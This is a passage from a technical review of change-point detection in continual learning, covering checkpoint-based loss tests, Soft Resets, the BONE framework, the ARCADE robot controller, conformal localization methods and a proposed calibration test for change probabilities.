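A change-point test that uses the current network's loss on each new batch, measured before training on it, can also reflect changes in the network, which is updated at every step. The losses fall as the network learns a task, and an unusual batch shifts the weights, which affects the losses on later batches.

Titsias and colleagues save a copy of the network's weights, called a checkpoint, and use it to score only the batches that arrive afterward. Because the checkpoint never changes, every batch is scored by the same function. If the batches are drawn independently from one distribution, the scores are also independent and identically distributed, even if the checkpoint is a poor model of the data.

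Such tests can raise too many false alarms when the values are not independent. In *Nonparametric Change-Point Detection for Modern Data*, Song (2026) simulated 1,000 sequences with no change point and a correlation of 0.5 between neighboring values. A test that treated the values as interchangeable found a change in 488 of them, although its nominal error rate was 5%.

Using a fixed copy also cancels errors that stay constant. In the linear model with thousands of parameters, underestimating the noise from the start pushed the change probability to almost 1 on batch after batch. A fixed copy that underestimates the noise in the same way has high losses throughout its window, but the test responds only to a difference between earlier and later losses.

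### The statistic and the error bound

Each test uses the scores of the $W$ batches since the checkpoint. It asks whether two Gaussians, one before and one after some split, fit the scores much better than a single Gaussian does. The maximized log-likelihood of $n$ values under a Gaussian is $-\tfrac n2(\log 2\pi V + 1)$, where $V$ is their variance. For a split after $k$ scores, twice the gain in log-likelihood is therefore

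$$G_k = W\log V_{1:W} - k\log V_{1:k} - (W-k)\log V_{k+1:W}.$$

The test statistic $Z$ is the largest $G_k$ among the splits that leave at least $a$ scores on each side. If $Z$ exceeds a threshold, the algorithm reports a change at the split that gave $Z$.

The threshold has to account for taking the maximum over all splits. In Song's simulations, thresholds with an error rate of about 5% at one fixed split had error rates of 30% to 51% when applied to that maximum. Titsias and colleagues set their thresholds by simulating $Z$ 100 million times for each window length.

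The continual-learning experiments use $W = 100$ and $a = 25$. The algorithm runs a test every $W - 2a = 50$ batches, so each possible change time is a candidate in exactly one test, and the algorithm stores only two checkpoints at a time. If $G_k$ is even higher just past the late end of the permitted range, the algorithm reports nothing and leaves the change to the next test.

Let $\delta$ be the permitted probability of a false detection between two real changes. Test $i$, counted from zero after the last detection, gets the error level $\delta_i = (1-\eta)\eta^i\delta$ with $\eta = 0.99$, and $h(\delta_i)$ is the threshold that $Z$ exceeds with probability $\delta_i$ when nothing has changed. The bound then takes two lines:

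$$\Pr(\text{false detection at test } i) \le \Pr(Z > h(\delta_i)) = \delta_i,$$

$$\Pr(\text{any false detection}) \le \sum_{i\ge 0}(1-\eta)\eta^i\delta = \delta.$$

The second line holds even though neighboring windows share half their batches, because the probability that at least one event occurs is at most the sum of the events' probabilities.

The first line assumes that, between changes, the scores are independent and Gaussian with a constant mean and variance. Using the checkpoint justifies the assumption of independence but not that of normality. An average over many images is roughly Gaussian by the central limit theorem, but a few badly misclassified images can dominate an average loss. For class labels, Titsias and colleagues therefore averaged the logarithm of each image's loss, which brought the histograms closer to a Gaussian.

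With $\delta = 10^{-4}$, the first test has an error level of one in a million and a threshold of 34.7. If a change in the middle of the window shifts the average score but not its spread, the shift must be at least 1.29 standard deviations of the batch scores for the test to detect it. That is 0.41 standard deviations of a single image's score for batches of 10 images and 0.13 for batches of 100, so the test can detect smaller changes with larger batches.

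### Finding task changes in continual learning

Titsias and colleagues first tested the method on a noisy series with seven jumps in its mean, using a moving average as the model. The method found every jump without a false alarm, even when they changed the learning rate from 0.1 to 0.001 or 0.5, which made the model fit badly.

They then trained networks on sequences of classification tasks without marking the boundaries:

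- Split-MNIST has five tasks, each with two digits to tell apart (0 and 1, then 2 and 3, and so on).
- Permuted-MNIST has ten tasks, each with its own fixed shuffling of the pixels in all ten digits.
- Split-CIFAR100 has 20 tasks with five kinds of images each.
- Two harder streams replace only one class at a time. One has nine tasks from MNIST and the other has 40 tasks from CIFAR-100.

The MNIST networks had two hidden layers of 100 units, and the CIFAR networks were 18-layer residual networks. Each task lasted at least 500 batches and then ended with probability 0.005 per batch, so tasks averaged about 700 batches. After each detection, the network got a new output layer, and 100 examples of the old task were kept for further training.

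Split-MNIST can be read as a pure covariate shift, since the labels in all five tasks follow one rule, whether the digit is even or odd. The loss rises at a task boundary because the network has never trained on the new digits.

As a baseline, Titsias and colleagues applied the run-length method to the current network's losses, without a checkpoint. They modeled the losses in each run as Gaussian with unknown mean and variance, and set the hazard to 1/500. The baseline reported a change when the probability that the newest batch began a new run exceeded a cut-off, then paused for 100 batches. This rule works only with a run-length convention like Fearnhead and Liu's.

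The table gives the Jaccard index, the number of correct detections divided by the total number of real changes and false detections. A detection counts as correct if it is within five batches of a real change. The scores are averages over ten runs. The ranges for the run-length method cover cut-offs of 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6.

| Stream | Checkpoint, batches of 10 | Run length, batches of 10 | Checkpoint, batches of 100 | Run length, batches of 100 |
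|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split-MNIST | 1.00 | 0.38–0.71 | 1.00 | 0.95–1.00 |
| Permuted-MNIST | 0.77 | 0.42–0.66 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Split-CIFAR100 | 0.98 | 0.85–0.96 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| MNIST, one class at a time | 0.72 | 0.41–0.45 | 0.98 | 0.81–0.86 |
| CIFAR-100, one class at a time | 0.24 | 0.02–0.07 | 0.98 | 0.86–0.96 |

The checkpoint test is clearly better with small batches and on the harder streams. Its perfect score on Split-MNIST is partly due to tuning, because Titsias and colleagues chose $\delta$ and $W$ on that stream, but they kept the same settings for the other streams.

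The test also benefits from hindsight, because it reports a change 25 to 75 batches after it happens and the Jaccard index does not penalize delay. The run-length baseline has to decide from the newest batch. *Monitoring Deforestation Using Multivariate Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection with Outliers* (2021) explains that such a rule can miss a change because uncertainty about the exact time splits the probability among neighboring steps. If three successive batches each have a probability of 0.28 of being the change point, a change has very probably occurred, but none passes a cut-off of 0.3. The paper instead adds up the probabilities over a range of run lengths. Titsias and colleagues did not try this, nor did they apply the run-length method to a saved copy's losses, so their comparison does not isolate the effect of the saved copy.

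The error bound did not hold on Permuted-MNIST with batches of 10. The method detected 97% of the real changes, but only 79% of its detections were correct, which is about two false detections per run of ten tasks. With $\delta = 10^{-4}$, there should be about one false detection per thousand runs. Misplaced detections cannot explain the difference, because each would also count as a missed change. Non-Gaussian scores are the most likely cause, since every detection was correct with batches of 20. $\delta$ is therefore hard to interpret as an error rate when batches are small.

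### A cut-off that moves with the batch size

On Split-MNIST, the best cut-off for the run-length probability was 0.6 with batches of 10 or 20, 0.4 or 0.5 with batches of 50, and 0.3 or 0.4 with batches of 100. A calibrated probability can also have a best cut-off that moves, but it should move the other way. If the Jaccard index is $J$, an extra alarm that is correct with probability $p$ adds $p$ to the numerator on average and $1-p$ to the denominator. It raises the index if

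$$\frac{p}{1-p} > J, \qquad\text{that is, if}\qquad p > \frac{J}{1+J}.$$

The best cut-off would therefore be about 0.42 at a score of 0.71, rising to 0.5 as the score approached 1. The pause after each alarm makes false alarms slightly more harmful, but not enough to explain a best cut-off of 0.6.

The published precision and recall give a rough count of the alarms with probabilities between two cut-offs. With batches of 10, lowering the cut-off from 0.6 to 0.3 added about 4.5 false alarms per run but only 0.2 correct detections. About one in twenty of the extra alarms was correct, whereas roughly one in two or three would be if the probabilities were calibrated. A probability near one half therefore usually meant a false alarm. With batches of 100, there were no false alarms at any cut-off, and raising it from 0.4 to 0.6 missed two of the 40 real changes, so the two alarms in that range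 were both correct.

This suggests overconfidence on small batches, but a test of calibration would need the probability for every batch, including those that raised no alarm. The cut-off also affects the data, because each alarm gives the network a new output layer and so changes its later losses, which means one false alarm may lead to others. The distribution of the losses also changes during a task while the network is still learning, so the run-length probability may be accurate for changes in the losses but not for changes of task.

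### What a single number leaves out

Song proves that no test based on a fixed summary of each observation can detect a change more often than it raises false alarms if the change leaves the summary's distribution the same. A checkpoint's loss is such a summary. Suppose a two-class classifier gives its preferred label a probability of 0.95 on every image and is wrong on 10% of them. If the labels then flip on the images it gets wrong and on another 10%, the classifier becomes right on the first group and wrong on the second. A fifth of the labels have changed, but the losses have the same distribution as before. *Early Concept Drift Detection via Prediction Uncertainty* (2024) proves the corresponding result for error rates. Li and colleagues' change variable could still respond, because its evidence depends on which images the network gets wrong and whether different weights would correct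 them.

The loss can also change when there is nothing new to learn. Hinder, Vaquet and colleagues (2022), in *On the Change of Decision Boundaries and Loss in Learning*, point out that more label noise raises the loss of every model but may leave the best model the same. They prove that if the lowest achievable loss is constant, a trained model's loss rises if and only if retraining would help, given enough data and a learning algorithm that approaches the best model. If the lowest achievable loss changes, the model's loss can rise when retraining would not help, or fail to rise when it would. *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (2023) concludes that the loss is a reasonable guide to when to update a model but is generally unsuitable for monitoring whether the distribution has changed.

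Many covariate shifts affect the loss. Hinder and colleagues changed only the inputs in 11 data sets and tested eight kinds of classifiers, and accuracy fell significantly in all but two combinations of data set and classifier. A shift that the network already handles would not change the loss.

Computing the loss requires labels. *Posterior Meta-Replay for Continual Learning* (2021) instead looked for task boundaries using a network's uncertainty about its predictions, which can be computed without labels. On Permuted-MNIST, this uncertainty appeared less sensitive to the choice of threshold than the loss was. However, if the labeling rule changes while the images stay familiar, uncertainty cannot reveal the change until the network has trained on the new labels.

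### Later tests on a model's losses

*Hierarchically Gated Experts for Efficient Online Continual Learning* (2024) trains several networks, each on its own task. It sets aside samples with unusually high losses and uses a z-test to compare their average loss with the network's usual losses. The test distinguishes isolated outliers from a lasting change.

Other work keeps the model frozen and drops the Gaussian assumption. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021) tests only for increases in a chosen loss and controls the false-alarm rate under continuous monitoring. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) shows that, for bounded losses, the expected detection delay is shorter when the loss increases more.

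Stamtelis and Koutsopoulos (2026), in *Sequential Testing on Complex and High Dimensional Data Streams*, show how much the Gaussian assumption can matter. They limit each of the model's errors to a fixed range, so that their bounds hold for any error distribution, and divide the test's permitted error probability among time steps in proportion to $1/t^2$. In one experiment, the task was to decide whether a sequence of network traffic was ordinary or a denial-of-service attack. A standard sequential test with Gaussians fitted to the model's errors missed 31% of the attacks, although it had labeled examples of both kinds. Their test, trained only on ordinary traffic, missed 0.4%. But it detects only shifts that make the errors larger or more variable, whereas the checkpoint test also responds when the loss falls.

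## Learning how much to forget instead of whether to switch

A yes-or-no change variable determines when a learner forgets, but the researcher has to choose in advance how much it forgets. In the image experiments of Li and colleagues, every accepted change cut the precision of every weight by a third, however far the photographs had been rotated. Some newer methods learn the amount from the data, and others convert the change probability into an amount. A graded amount can't be overconfident in the way that a change probability of 0.9999 can, but it can still be badly wrong.

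### Pulling weights back toward their starting values

A network that trains on a long series of different tasks often gets worse at learning new ones, which researchers call loss of plasticity. One remedy is to reset weights to random starting values, at the cost of whatever they had learned. Galashov, Titsias and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Stationary Learning of Neural Networks with Automatic Soft Parameter Reset*, proposed moving the weights only part of the way back. Their method, Soft Resets, assumes that every weight $w$ drifts before each new batch:

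$$p(w_{t+1}\mid w_t,\gamma_t)=\mathcal N\big(w_{t+1};\;\gamma_t w_t+(1-\gamma_t)\mu_0,\;(1-\gamma_t^2)\,\sigma_0^2\big).$$

Here $\mu_0$ and $\sigma_0^2$ are the mean and variance of the weight's initialization distribution, and $\gamma_t$ lies between 0 and 1. If the old posterior has mean $\mu_t$ and variance $\sigma_t^2$, the prior for the new batch has mean $\gamma_t\mu_t+(1-\gamma_t)\mu_0$ and variance $\gamma_t^2\sigma_t^2+(1-\gamma_t^2)\sigma_0^2$. The prior equals the old posterior when $\gamma_t=1$ and the initialization distribution when $\gamma_t=0$.

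However often the drift repeats, it never pushes the variance above $\sigma_0^2$, unlike repeated broadening by $\beta$, which widens unused weights without limit.

A $\gamma$ close to 1 can still cause a lot of forgetting. The table shows how much of its precision a weight keeps when $\sigma_0^2=1$, for different standard deviations of its old posterior.

| $\gamma$ | Old s.d. 0.5 | Old s.d. 0.1 | Old s.d. 0.01 |
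|---|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | 99% | 83% | 5% |
| 0.99 | 94% | 34% | 0.5% |
| 0.9 | 64% | 5% | 0.05% |

The most precisely known weights lose the most, as they do when a learner adds a fixed variance to every weight.

### Fitting the rate to each batch

Soft Resets looks for the $\gamma$ that makes the new labels most probable, averaged over the drifted prior. The cheapest version handles each batch in four steps:

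1. Predict the labels with the current weights.
2. Set $\gamma$ to 1 in every layer.
3. Draw one random set of weights from the drifted prior, and take one gradient step on $\gamma$ that makes the correct labels more probable.
4. Move the weights to the drifted mean, then train on the same batch with the learning rate multiplied by $\gamma^2+(1-\gamma^2)/s^2$.

The constant $s$ is the assumed ratio of a weight's current standard deviation to its initial one. With $s=0.9$, even a full reset raises the learning rate by only 23%. This version takes about twice as much computation as ordinary training. A Bayesian version, which tracks a variance for every weight and takes ten steps on $\gamma$ and ten on the weights, takes about 30 times as much.

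Galashov and colleagues use a linear approximation to show that $\gamma$ falls when moving the weights back toward their starting values would reduce the loss on the new batch, and when the gradient of the loss is large. If the new data require the weights to move further from their starting values, $\gamma$ tends to stay high, so even a real change may barely lower it.

Starting each fit at 1 favors the assumption that nothing has changed. It also makes the scale of $\gamma$ depend on the step size used in training, because $1-\gamma$ is proportional to the step size after a single step. Galashov and colleagues tried step sizes between 0.0001 and 0.5 and chose the one that gave the fewest prediction errors. Two runs could therefore assign $\gamma=0.999$ and $\gamma=0.9$ to the same batch only because their step sizes differ.

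### Results on plasticity benchmarks

The benchmarks used 10,000 images from MNIST or CIFAR-10. Each new task either shuffled the pixels of every image in a new way or gave every image a new random label, which is a pure concept shift. Galashov and colleagues measured accuracy on each batch before training on it, and compared Soft Resets with these baselines:

- ordinary training
- a full reset at every task boundary
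- a penalty that pulls the weights toward their starting values
- "shrink and perturb", which shrinks all weights slightly and adds noise at every step

Soft Resets was more accurate than the full reset on every benchmark, although only the full reset had access to the task boundaries. Its lead was larger when tasks were so short that a network starting from scratch reached only 50% accuracy. Discarding everything hurts accuracy more when there is little time to relearn it. The Bayesian version did best overall. The penalty toward the starting values worked well only when tasks were long enough for the network to memorize the labels.

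In another test with 200 tasks, between 20% and 60% of the labels were random. All methods performed similarly on the shortest tasks, and Soft Resets' lead over ordinary training grew with task length. In reinforcement learning with two simulated walking robots, Soft Resets' advantage increased with the number of training steps per batch of new experience. $\gamma$ changed mostly in the networks that estimate future reward and hardly at all in the network that chooses actions.

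Over the first 20 tasks with random labels, $\gamma$ dropped sharply at the task boundaries. The size of the drop also depended on the size of the change. When Galashov and colleagues shuffled square patches instead of single pixels, $\gamma$ fell less with larger patches, which left more of each image intact. This is the best evidence that the fitted rate is informative, but they did not count drops away from the boundaries, so its false alarm rate is unknown.

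### How overconfidence reappears in the rate

The one-mean model shows what a fully optimized $\gamma$ would do. As before, the old estimate is based on 100 points, the batch has another 100, and the noise variance is 1. The initial distribution has variance 1 and, for simplicity, is centered on the old estimate. The best $\gamma$ is 1 if the squared gap is below 0.02, and otherwise it is the value that makes the predicted variance of the gap equal to the squared gap.

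A gap of 0.2 gives $\gamma=0.99$, and the learner moves 0.15 toward the batch average, which is between the 0.12 of the partial reset and the 0.198 of the full one. A gap of 1 gives $\gamma=0.10$, close to a full reset. The learner thus forgets more when the gap is larger, without a threshold at which its behavior switches.

However, the fitted value does not show how weak the evidence for it may be. For the gap of 0.2, the data favor $\gamma=0.99$ over $\gamma=1$ by only 0.15 nats. Even if nothing ever changed, the best $\gamma$ for a single parameter would fall below 1 on 32% of batches, because the gap would exceed one standard deviation that often.

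Sharing one $\gamma$ across a layer averages out this noise. Galashov and colleagues found that a separate $\gamma$ for every weight worked badly in the versions of their method that need less compute, but well in the Bayesian version. They suspect the Bayesian version benefits from its estimate of each weight's uncertainty.

Sharing doesn't help if the model is wrong in the same way for every parameter. Suppose that thousands of parameters share one $\gamma$, nothing ever changes, and the true noise variance is 1.5 times the assumed one. The learner should average over all the data, but fully optimizing $\gamma$ fits the excess error as drift. Ignoring the slight pull on the means, the learner eventually gives each new batch a weight of one half, however long the stream. If the true variance is only 1.1 times the assumed one, the weight is one sixth.

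A yes-or-no variable with $\beta=2/3$ would flag almost every batch in the first case, but it would give each new batch a weight of only one third, because $\beta$ limits how much the learner can forget at once. The graded variable removes the false certainty about whether a change occurred, but it lets the same error in the noise variance cause more forgetting. Soft Resets would probably not forget this much, since it takes only one or ten steps from $\gamma=1$.

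The rate implies constant change in a stream that never changed, but checking the predictions would not reveal this. Once the rate has settled, the predicted variance of the gap between the old estimate and the next batch average is exactly right, so the forecasts of batch averages are calibrated.

The usual definition of calibration does not apply to the rate, because the rate is not the probability of an event. One could instead simulate weights that drift at a known rate and check whether 90% intervals for $\gamma$ contain the true value 90% of the time. But Soft Resets produces a single value without an interval, and a network trained on real data has no true rate to compare it with. Galashov and colleagues did not test calibration in either sense.

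### Five choices that define a method

The general framework of Duran-Martin and colleagues, BONE (Bayesian online learning in non-stationary environments), makes it easier to see how these methods differ. It describes each method by three modeling choices and two algorithmic ones:

- a model that predicts the outputs, such as a neural network
- an auxiliary variable that describes how the data have changed
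- a prior over the weights for each value of that variable
- an algorithm that updates the weights
- an algorithm that weights the possible values of the auxiliary variable

| Method | Auxiliary variable | Prior for the next batch | Weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | History of yes-or-no changes | Same mean, precision multiplied by $\beta$ after a change | Probabilities of a few histories |
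| Adams and MacKay | Run length | Posterior from the current run, or the initial prior | Probabilities of all run lengths |
| Galashov and colleagues | Continuous rate | Old posterior pulled toward the initial distribution | One fitted value |
| Constant forgetting | None | Same pull or added noise at every step | None |

BONE calls the continuous rate the "changepoint probability". This is misleading, because a rate of 1 means no drift and the fit selects one rate instead of estimating how often changes occur.

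Duran-Martin and colleagues also used the framework to design a method that does turn a probability into a rate. It tracks one run length and computes the probability $\nu$ that the run continues, which equals $1-m$ when the alternative is a full reset. If $\nu$ is at or below a threshold, the method resets fully. Otherwise it uses $\nu$ in place of $\gamma$ in the drift formula.

If the run continues with probability $\nu$, the correct prior is a mixture of the old posterior and the initial distribution. The drift formula gives exactly the mean of this mixture, and nearly the right variance if the old estimate lies one initial standard deviation from the initial mean.

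In this method, the rate is calibrated if $1-\nu$ matches how often new regimes begin. Small errors matter more than for a yes-or-no decision. With an initial variance of 1, a weight known to within 0.1 keeps 34% of its precision at $m=0.01$ but only 9% at $m=0.05$, whereas a greedy learner would treat both values of $m$ as "no change".

The method also uses every observation twice, once to compute $\nu$ and again to update the weights under the prior that $\nu$ determines. An exact mixture would start from the prior probability of a change and use each observation once. Duran-Martin and colleagues do not report whether $\nu$ is calibrated.

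### Gradual drift, sudden jumps and both together

Duran-Martin and colleagues compared the new method with greedy run-length inference, a learned continuous rate like that of Soft Resets, and constant added noise. Some experiments also included other versions of the run-length method.

| Experiment | What changes | Best predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Two-class problem, 720 steps | The boundary rotates by 5 degrees per step | New method |
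| Ten slot machines, 10,000 steps | Payoff probabilities drift by about 0.03 per step | New method, as with the rotating boundary |
| Two-class problem with drift and jumps | Weights drift by about 0.01 per step and jump with probability 0.01 | Run-length method with more than three hypotheses |
| Hourly electricity demand, 31,912 observations | Daily cycles, and a break in March 2020 | New method |
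| Joined quadratic curves, 100 trials | The curve changes abruptly but stays connected | New method |
| Regression with extreme outliers, 30 trials | Coefficients jump with probability 0.01 | Run-length method that gives outliers less weight |

Graded forgetting did best under gradual drift. On the rotating boundary, the run-length method did worse even with more hypotheses and a different hazard. This makes sense because the method assumes that nothing changes within a run, so it can follow a drift only by inferring one false change after another.

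When jumps accompanied slow drift, the three methods with graded or constant forgetting performed about equally well, and greedy run-length inference did worst. But with more than three hypotheses, run-length inference outperformed all three. Tracking several run lengths, like keeping a beam of histories, lets the method wait for more data, whereas a method with a single graded rate has to respond at once. The regression with outliers is the only experiment with purely abrupt, unconnected changes, and it did not include the new method.

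The electricity data show that a change probability may have little to do with the change that matters. The network had two hidden layers of four units, and Duran-Martin and colleagues tuned each method on the first 300 hours. Before March 2020, greedy run-length inference reset about twice a day, apparently in response to the daily cycle in demand. Around March 7, demand lost much of this cycle, probably because of Covid restrictions. The resets then stopped, and the method adapted more slowly just when its weights had become outdated.

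The difference between predicting well and detecting changes well shows most clearly on the joined curves. The new method had the lowest prediction error but found far fewer change points than there were. A run-length method with a prior adapted to connected curves came close to the true number but predicted less accurately. With partial forgetting, a model can adapt to a change without a change ever becoming more probable than no change under its inference.

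### A robot controller that keeps most of its last layer

ARCADE, the robot controller of Yadav and colleagues, keeps the yes-or-no variable but averages its predictions over several histories. The forgetting that affects the robot is therefore graded. The linear layer that keeps learning uses features $z_t$ from the frozen network to correct a simple physical model. With noise variance $\sigma^2$, the precision of this layer's weights changes by

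$$\Lambda_t=\beta^{2s_t}\Lambda_{t-1}+\frac{1}{\sigma^2}z_tz_t^\top.$$

Yadav and colleagues prove that uncertainty about these weights adds at most

$$\min\left\{\tau^2R^2,\ \frac{R^2\sigma^2}{\alpha\,t}\right\}$$

to the variance of a prediction. Here $\tau^2$ is each weight's initial variance, $R$ is the greatest possible length of $z_t$, and $t$ counts the observations since the last change. The constant $\alpha$ measures how much the observations reveal about the direction they cover least.

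The proof also assumes that a change never leaves the weights less certain than they were before deployment, which the update does not guarantee. With $\beta=0.9$, ten accepted changes would multiply the variance by 8 in any direction that new data do not inform. Yadav and colleagues mention that one could limit this growth by adding the initial precision back at each change. The drift formula of Soft Resets already contains such a limit.

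ARCADE's algorithm appears to count some evidence twice when it ranks histories. It adds the log-likelihood of the new observation to the log of the change probability, which already includes that likelihood. If the evidence favors a change by 3 nats and the prior probability of a change is 0.05, the value used in all the experiments, the continuation with a change should get 51% of its parent history's weight, but the algorithm gives it 95%. Variational beam search, by contrast, omits the evidence that distinguishes histories with different pasts.

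In simulation, Yadav and colleagues tested a cart balancing a pole. They ran ten trajectories of 120 steps and disturbed them at steps 0, 40 and 80 by pushing the cart or making the cart and pole 10% lighter. The cumulative prediction error was 5.8 with the change variable and 10.3 without it. A network that updated its last layer by gradient descent had an error of 17.8, and the version without online learning had an error of 24.0. In an example run, the detected changes closely matched the times of the disturbances.

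In each flight, the real quadrotor traced a figure eight with a swinging load, which it dropped partway through. The table gives the tracking error in meters over ten trials per setting.

| Load and speed | Physical model only | ARCADE without change variable | ARCADE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75 g, 0.5 m/s | 0.086 | 0.065 | 0.054 |
| 125 g, 1.5 m/s | 0.102 | 0.070 | 0.058 |
| 175 g, 2.5 m/s | 0.269 | 0.135 | 0.120 |

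ARCADE also recovered fastest after the drop. With the 175-gram load, tracking 30 histories instead of 5 lowered the error from 0.128 to 0.118 meters and took almost no extra time per step.

It is less clear that detecting the drop caused the improvement. The change variable reduced the error by 0.9 to 1.5 centimeters across all nine combinations of load and speed. The percentage reduction was smaller with the heaviest load (11%) than with the lighter ones (16% to 18%), although dropping a heavier load changes the robot's dynamics more.

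The published settings raise the same doubt. For the quadrotor, $\beta$ was 0.997, so an accepted change keeps 99.4% of the precision, and the two hypotheses make almost identical predictions. By the paper's formulas, $m$ exceeds one half only if one output misses its prediction by at least 31 standard deviations, or all 13 outputs miss theirs by nearly nine. On ordinary steps, $m$ stays close to its prior of 0.05. At 30 control steps per second, this prior implies 1.5 changes per second, although the flight had only one drop.

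The cart simulation used $\beta=0.9$, which keeps 81% of the precision. Confident detection is much more plausible at this setting, because an error of about six standard deviations in one output can be enough. Neither experiment compared ARCADE with the same linear layer under a constant rate of forgetting, so the results do not show how much of the gain depends on the timing of the forgetting. The image experiments of Li and colleagues also left this question open.

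Yadav and colleagues describe the model's uncertainty as calibrated but leave a systematic study of calibration under model mismatch to future work. The cart simulation would be a good place to start, because the experimenters chose when every disturbance occurred and could score $m$ at each step against those times.

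## Measured coverage, guaranteed alarms and decisions

Outside deep learning, researchers often simulate data with known changes and check a method's stated uncertainty against them. Most of these studies test uncertainty about when a change happened, not whether one did, but they show what a test of the change probability $m$ would need.

### Credible sets for the time of a change

*A Bayesian framework for change-point detection with uncertainty quantification* (Berlind, Cappello and Madrid Padilla, 2025) presents MICH, a model that analyzes a complete series offline and uses no neural network. For each change in mean or variance, MICH computes the posterior probability that the change occurred at each possible time. To form a 90% credible set, it adds times from most to least probable until their probabilities total at least 0.9. If four successive times have probabilities of 0.6, 0.25,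 0.1 and 0.05, the set contains the first three.

MICH assigns a location to each change in its model, even when nothing has changed. In that case the posterior spreads over much of the series, so the credible set is very wide. MICH therefore reports a change only if the set contains at most $(\log T)^{1.5}$ of the $T$ times, which is 18 when $T = 1{,}000$. An earlier rule accepted sets of up to half the series, which could cause too many false alarms.

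Berlind and colleagues simulated series of 100 to 1,000 points with two, five or ten changes, using 5,000 replicates. The 90% sets reached their stated coverage in every setting and were 10 to 50 times smaller than those of competing methods. This is encouraging because MICH relies on the same kind of approximation as the networks of Li and colleagues. It maximizes an ELBO and treats the changes as independent in the posterior. But MICH estimates only a location and one or two sizes for each change, and the simulated noise followed its model.

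The coverage figure also leaves out missed changes, because a change counts only if MICH places an estimate near it, within 15 points for a series of 1,000. A method that found 60 of 100 changes and covered 54 of those would have 90% coverage. This coverage does not measure how often a reported change is real, which is what $m$ is supposed to express.

### Coverage without a model of the data

Hore and Ramdas (2026), in *Conformal changepoint localization*, guarantee coverage without assuming any particular distribution. Their method, CONCH, is also offline. It assumes that the series has exactly one change and that the data on each side are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. For each candidate time $t$, it takes four steps:

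1. Compute a score for how plausible $t$ is as the change point.
2. Shuffle the data up to $t$ among themselves and the data after $t$ among themselves, and recompute the score. The experiments repeat this 300 times.
3. Let $p_t$ be the share of orderings, including the original, that score no higher than the original.
4. Keep $t$ in the confidence set if $p_t > \alpha$.

If $t$ is the true change point, all these orderings are equally probable, so $p_t$ is at most $\alpha$ with probability at most $\alpha$. The set therefore contains the true change point with probability at least $1-\alpha$ for any score and any series length, although a poor score makes the set wider.

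Two of the experiments take their scores from a frozen neural network. In the first, 350 grayscale photographs are followed by 450 sketches, and the 95% set computed from the scores of a network trained to tell them apart contains only positions 350 and 351. In the second, a language model scores 1,000 film reviews that switch from positive to negative after the 400th, and the set is again two positions wide. When the share of positive reviews falls only from 60% to 40%, the set runs from 326 to 463.

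CONCH can also recalibrate the output of another method. If that method gives a p-value for each time and a best estimate $t_0$, the score is the p-value at $t$ divided by the p-value at $t_0$. A Bayesian method's posterior probabilities could also be used as scores, since any score is valid. An overconfident method tends to be just as overconfident on the shuffled data, so its extreme values have little effect on the result. Tempering the posterior would make no difference, because only the ranking of the scores matters.

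Applying this to variational beam search on a stream of 100 batches with one change would require 29,700 runs, with 300 shuffles at each of 99 candidate times. At five hours per run, as in the image experiments, that would take about 17 years on six graphics processors. Hore and Ramdas describe a version that needs less computation. It learns the score from half the data and then holds it fixed.

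If nothing has changed, the whole series is exchangeable, and each candidate time stays in the set with probability at least $1-\alpha$. A 95% set then contains, on average, at least 95% of the candidate times. As with MICH, a very wide set suggests there may have been no change, but neither method converts its width into a probability of no change.

### Dating a change after an online alarm

These guarantees fail if an online detector decides when to stop collecting data. For example, if a detector stops at the first value above 3, the last value is always the largest. The data are then no longer exchangeable, and shuffling them produces sequences on which the detector would have stopped earlier.

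*Distribution-free changepoint localization after sequential change detection* (Saha and Ramdas, 2026) gives a confidence set for the change time after a detector has raised an alarm. For each candidate time $t$, the method runs one sequential test forward from $t$ for evidence that the change came later, and another backward from just before $t$ for evidence that it came earlier. The set includes $t$ if both test statistics stay below $1/(\alpha \hat r_t)$, where $\hat r_t$ estimates the probability that the detector would still be running at time $t$ if nothing had changed. The set contains the true change time with probability at least $1-2\alpha$, given that the alarm came after the change. The method does not need a neural network, although a pretrained one can supply the scores.

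The condition about the alarm is unavoidable for many detectors. If a detector raises a false alarm every 1,000 steps on average and the change comes at step 100,000, the alarm has almost certainly sounded before the change, when the data contain no information about it. Coverage without this condition is possible if the detector limits the probability of ever raising a false alarm. With a limit of 1% and $\alpha = 0.05$, the set contains the true time with probability at least $0.90 \times 0.99$, or 89%.

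The simplest version of the method estimates $\hat r_t$ by running the detector on random numbers. This works only if the timing of false alarms does not depend on the data's distribution, but it usually would for an alarm rule based on a network's $m$. Saha and Ramdas treat such detectors separately, under an additional assumption.

### A calibration test for the change probability

All three methods date a change. Testing whether $m$ correctly states the probability of one requires many batches with and without changes. One could run the test as follows:

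1. Before each batch, change the distribution with a fixed probability, say 0.1, regardless of what happened before. Set $\xi_0 = \log(0.1/0.9) = -2.2$ to match.
2. Record $L_1$, $L_0$, $m$ and the true $s_t$ for every batch.
3. Repeat with batches of 100, 1,000 and 10,000 examples and networks of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 weights.
4. For each of the nine combinations, compare the Brier and log scores with those of a forecaster who always answers 0.1. That forecaster scores 0.09 and 0.325.

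The changes should come at random, as the model assumes, rather than in a three-batch cycle as in the image experiments. The old data should be worth about the same number of batches in each comparison, because otherwise an apparent effect of batch size might come from the precision of the old estimate. A partial reset may take several batches to reach a new regime, so the experimenter has to decide in advance whether to count a high $m$ one batch after a change as correct.

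Running the test on both simulated data and real images would separate errors in the lower bound from errors in the model. The planted changes should include relabeling as well as rotation or noise, so that $m$ can be scored separately under concept shift and covariate shift.

The linear model from the discussion of overconfidence illustrates the results the test might give. The table lists the model's expected log score when the old data carry as much weight as one batch, $\beta = 2/3$, and a change of the assumed size occurs in one batch in ten.

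| Independent parameters | Correct noise variance | True noise variance 1.2 times the assumed one |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| 100 | 0.23 | 0.46 |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 6.0 |
| 10,000 | below 0.01 | 74 |

With 10 parameters, $m$ is hardly better than the base rate, and the error in the noise does little harm. With 10,000, $m$ is almost exactly 0 or 1 in both columns, but it is nearly always right in the first and flags practically every batch in the second. A few dozen batches with known changes would be enough to tell which case applies, which would be hard to do from the distribution of $m$ alone.

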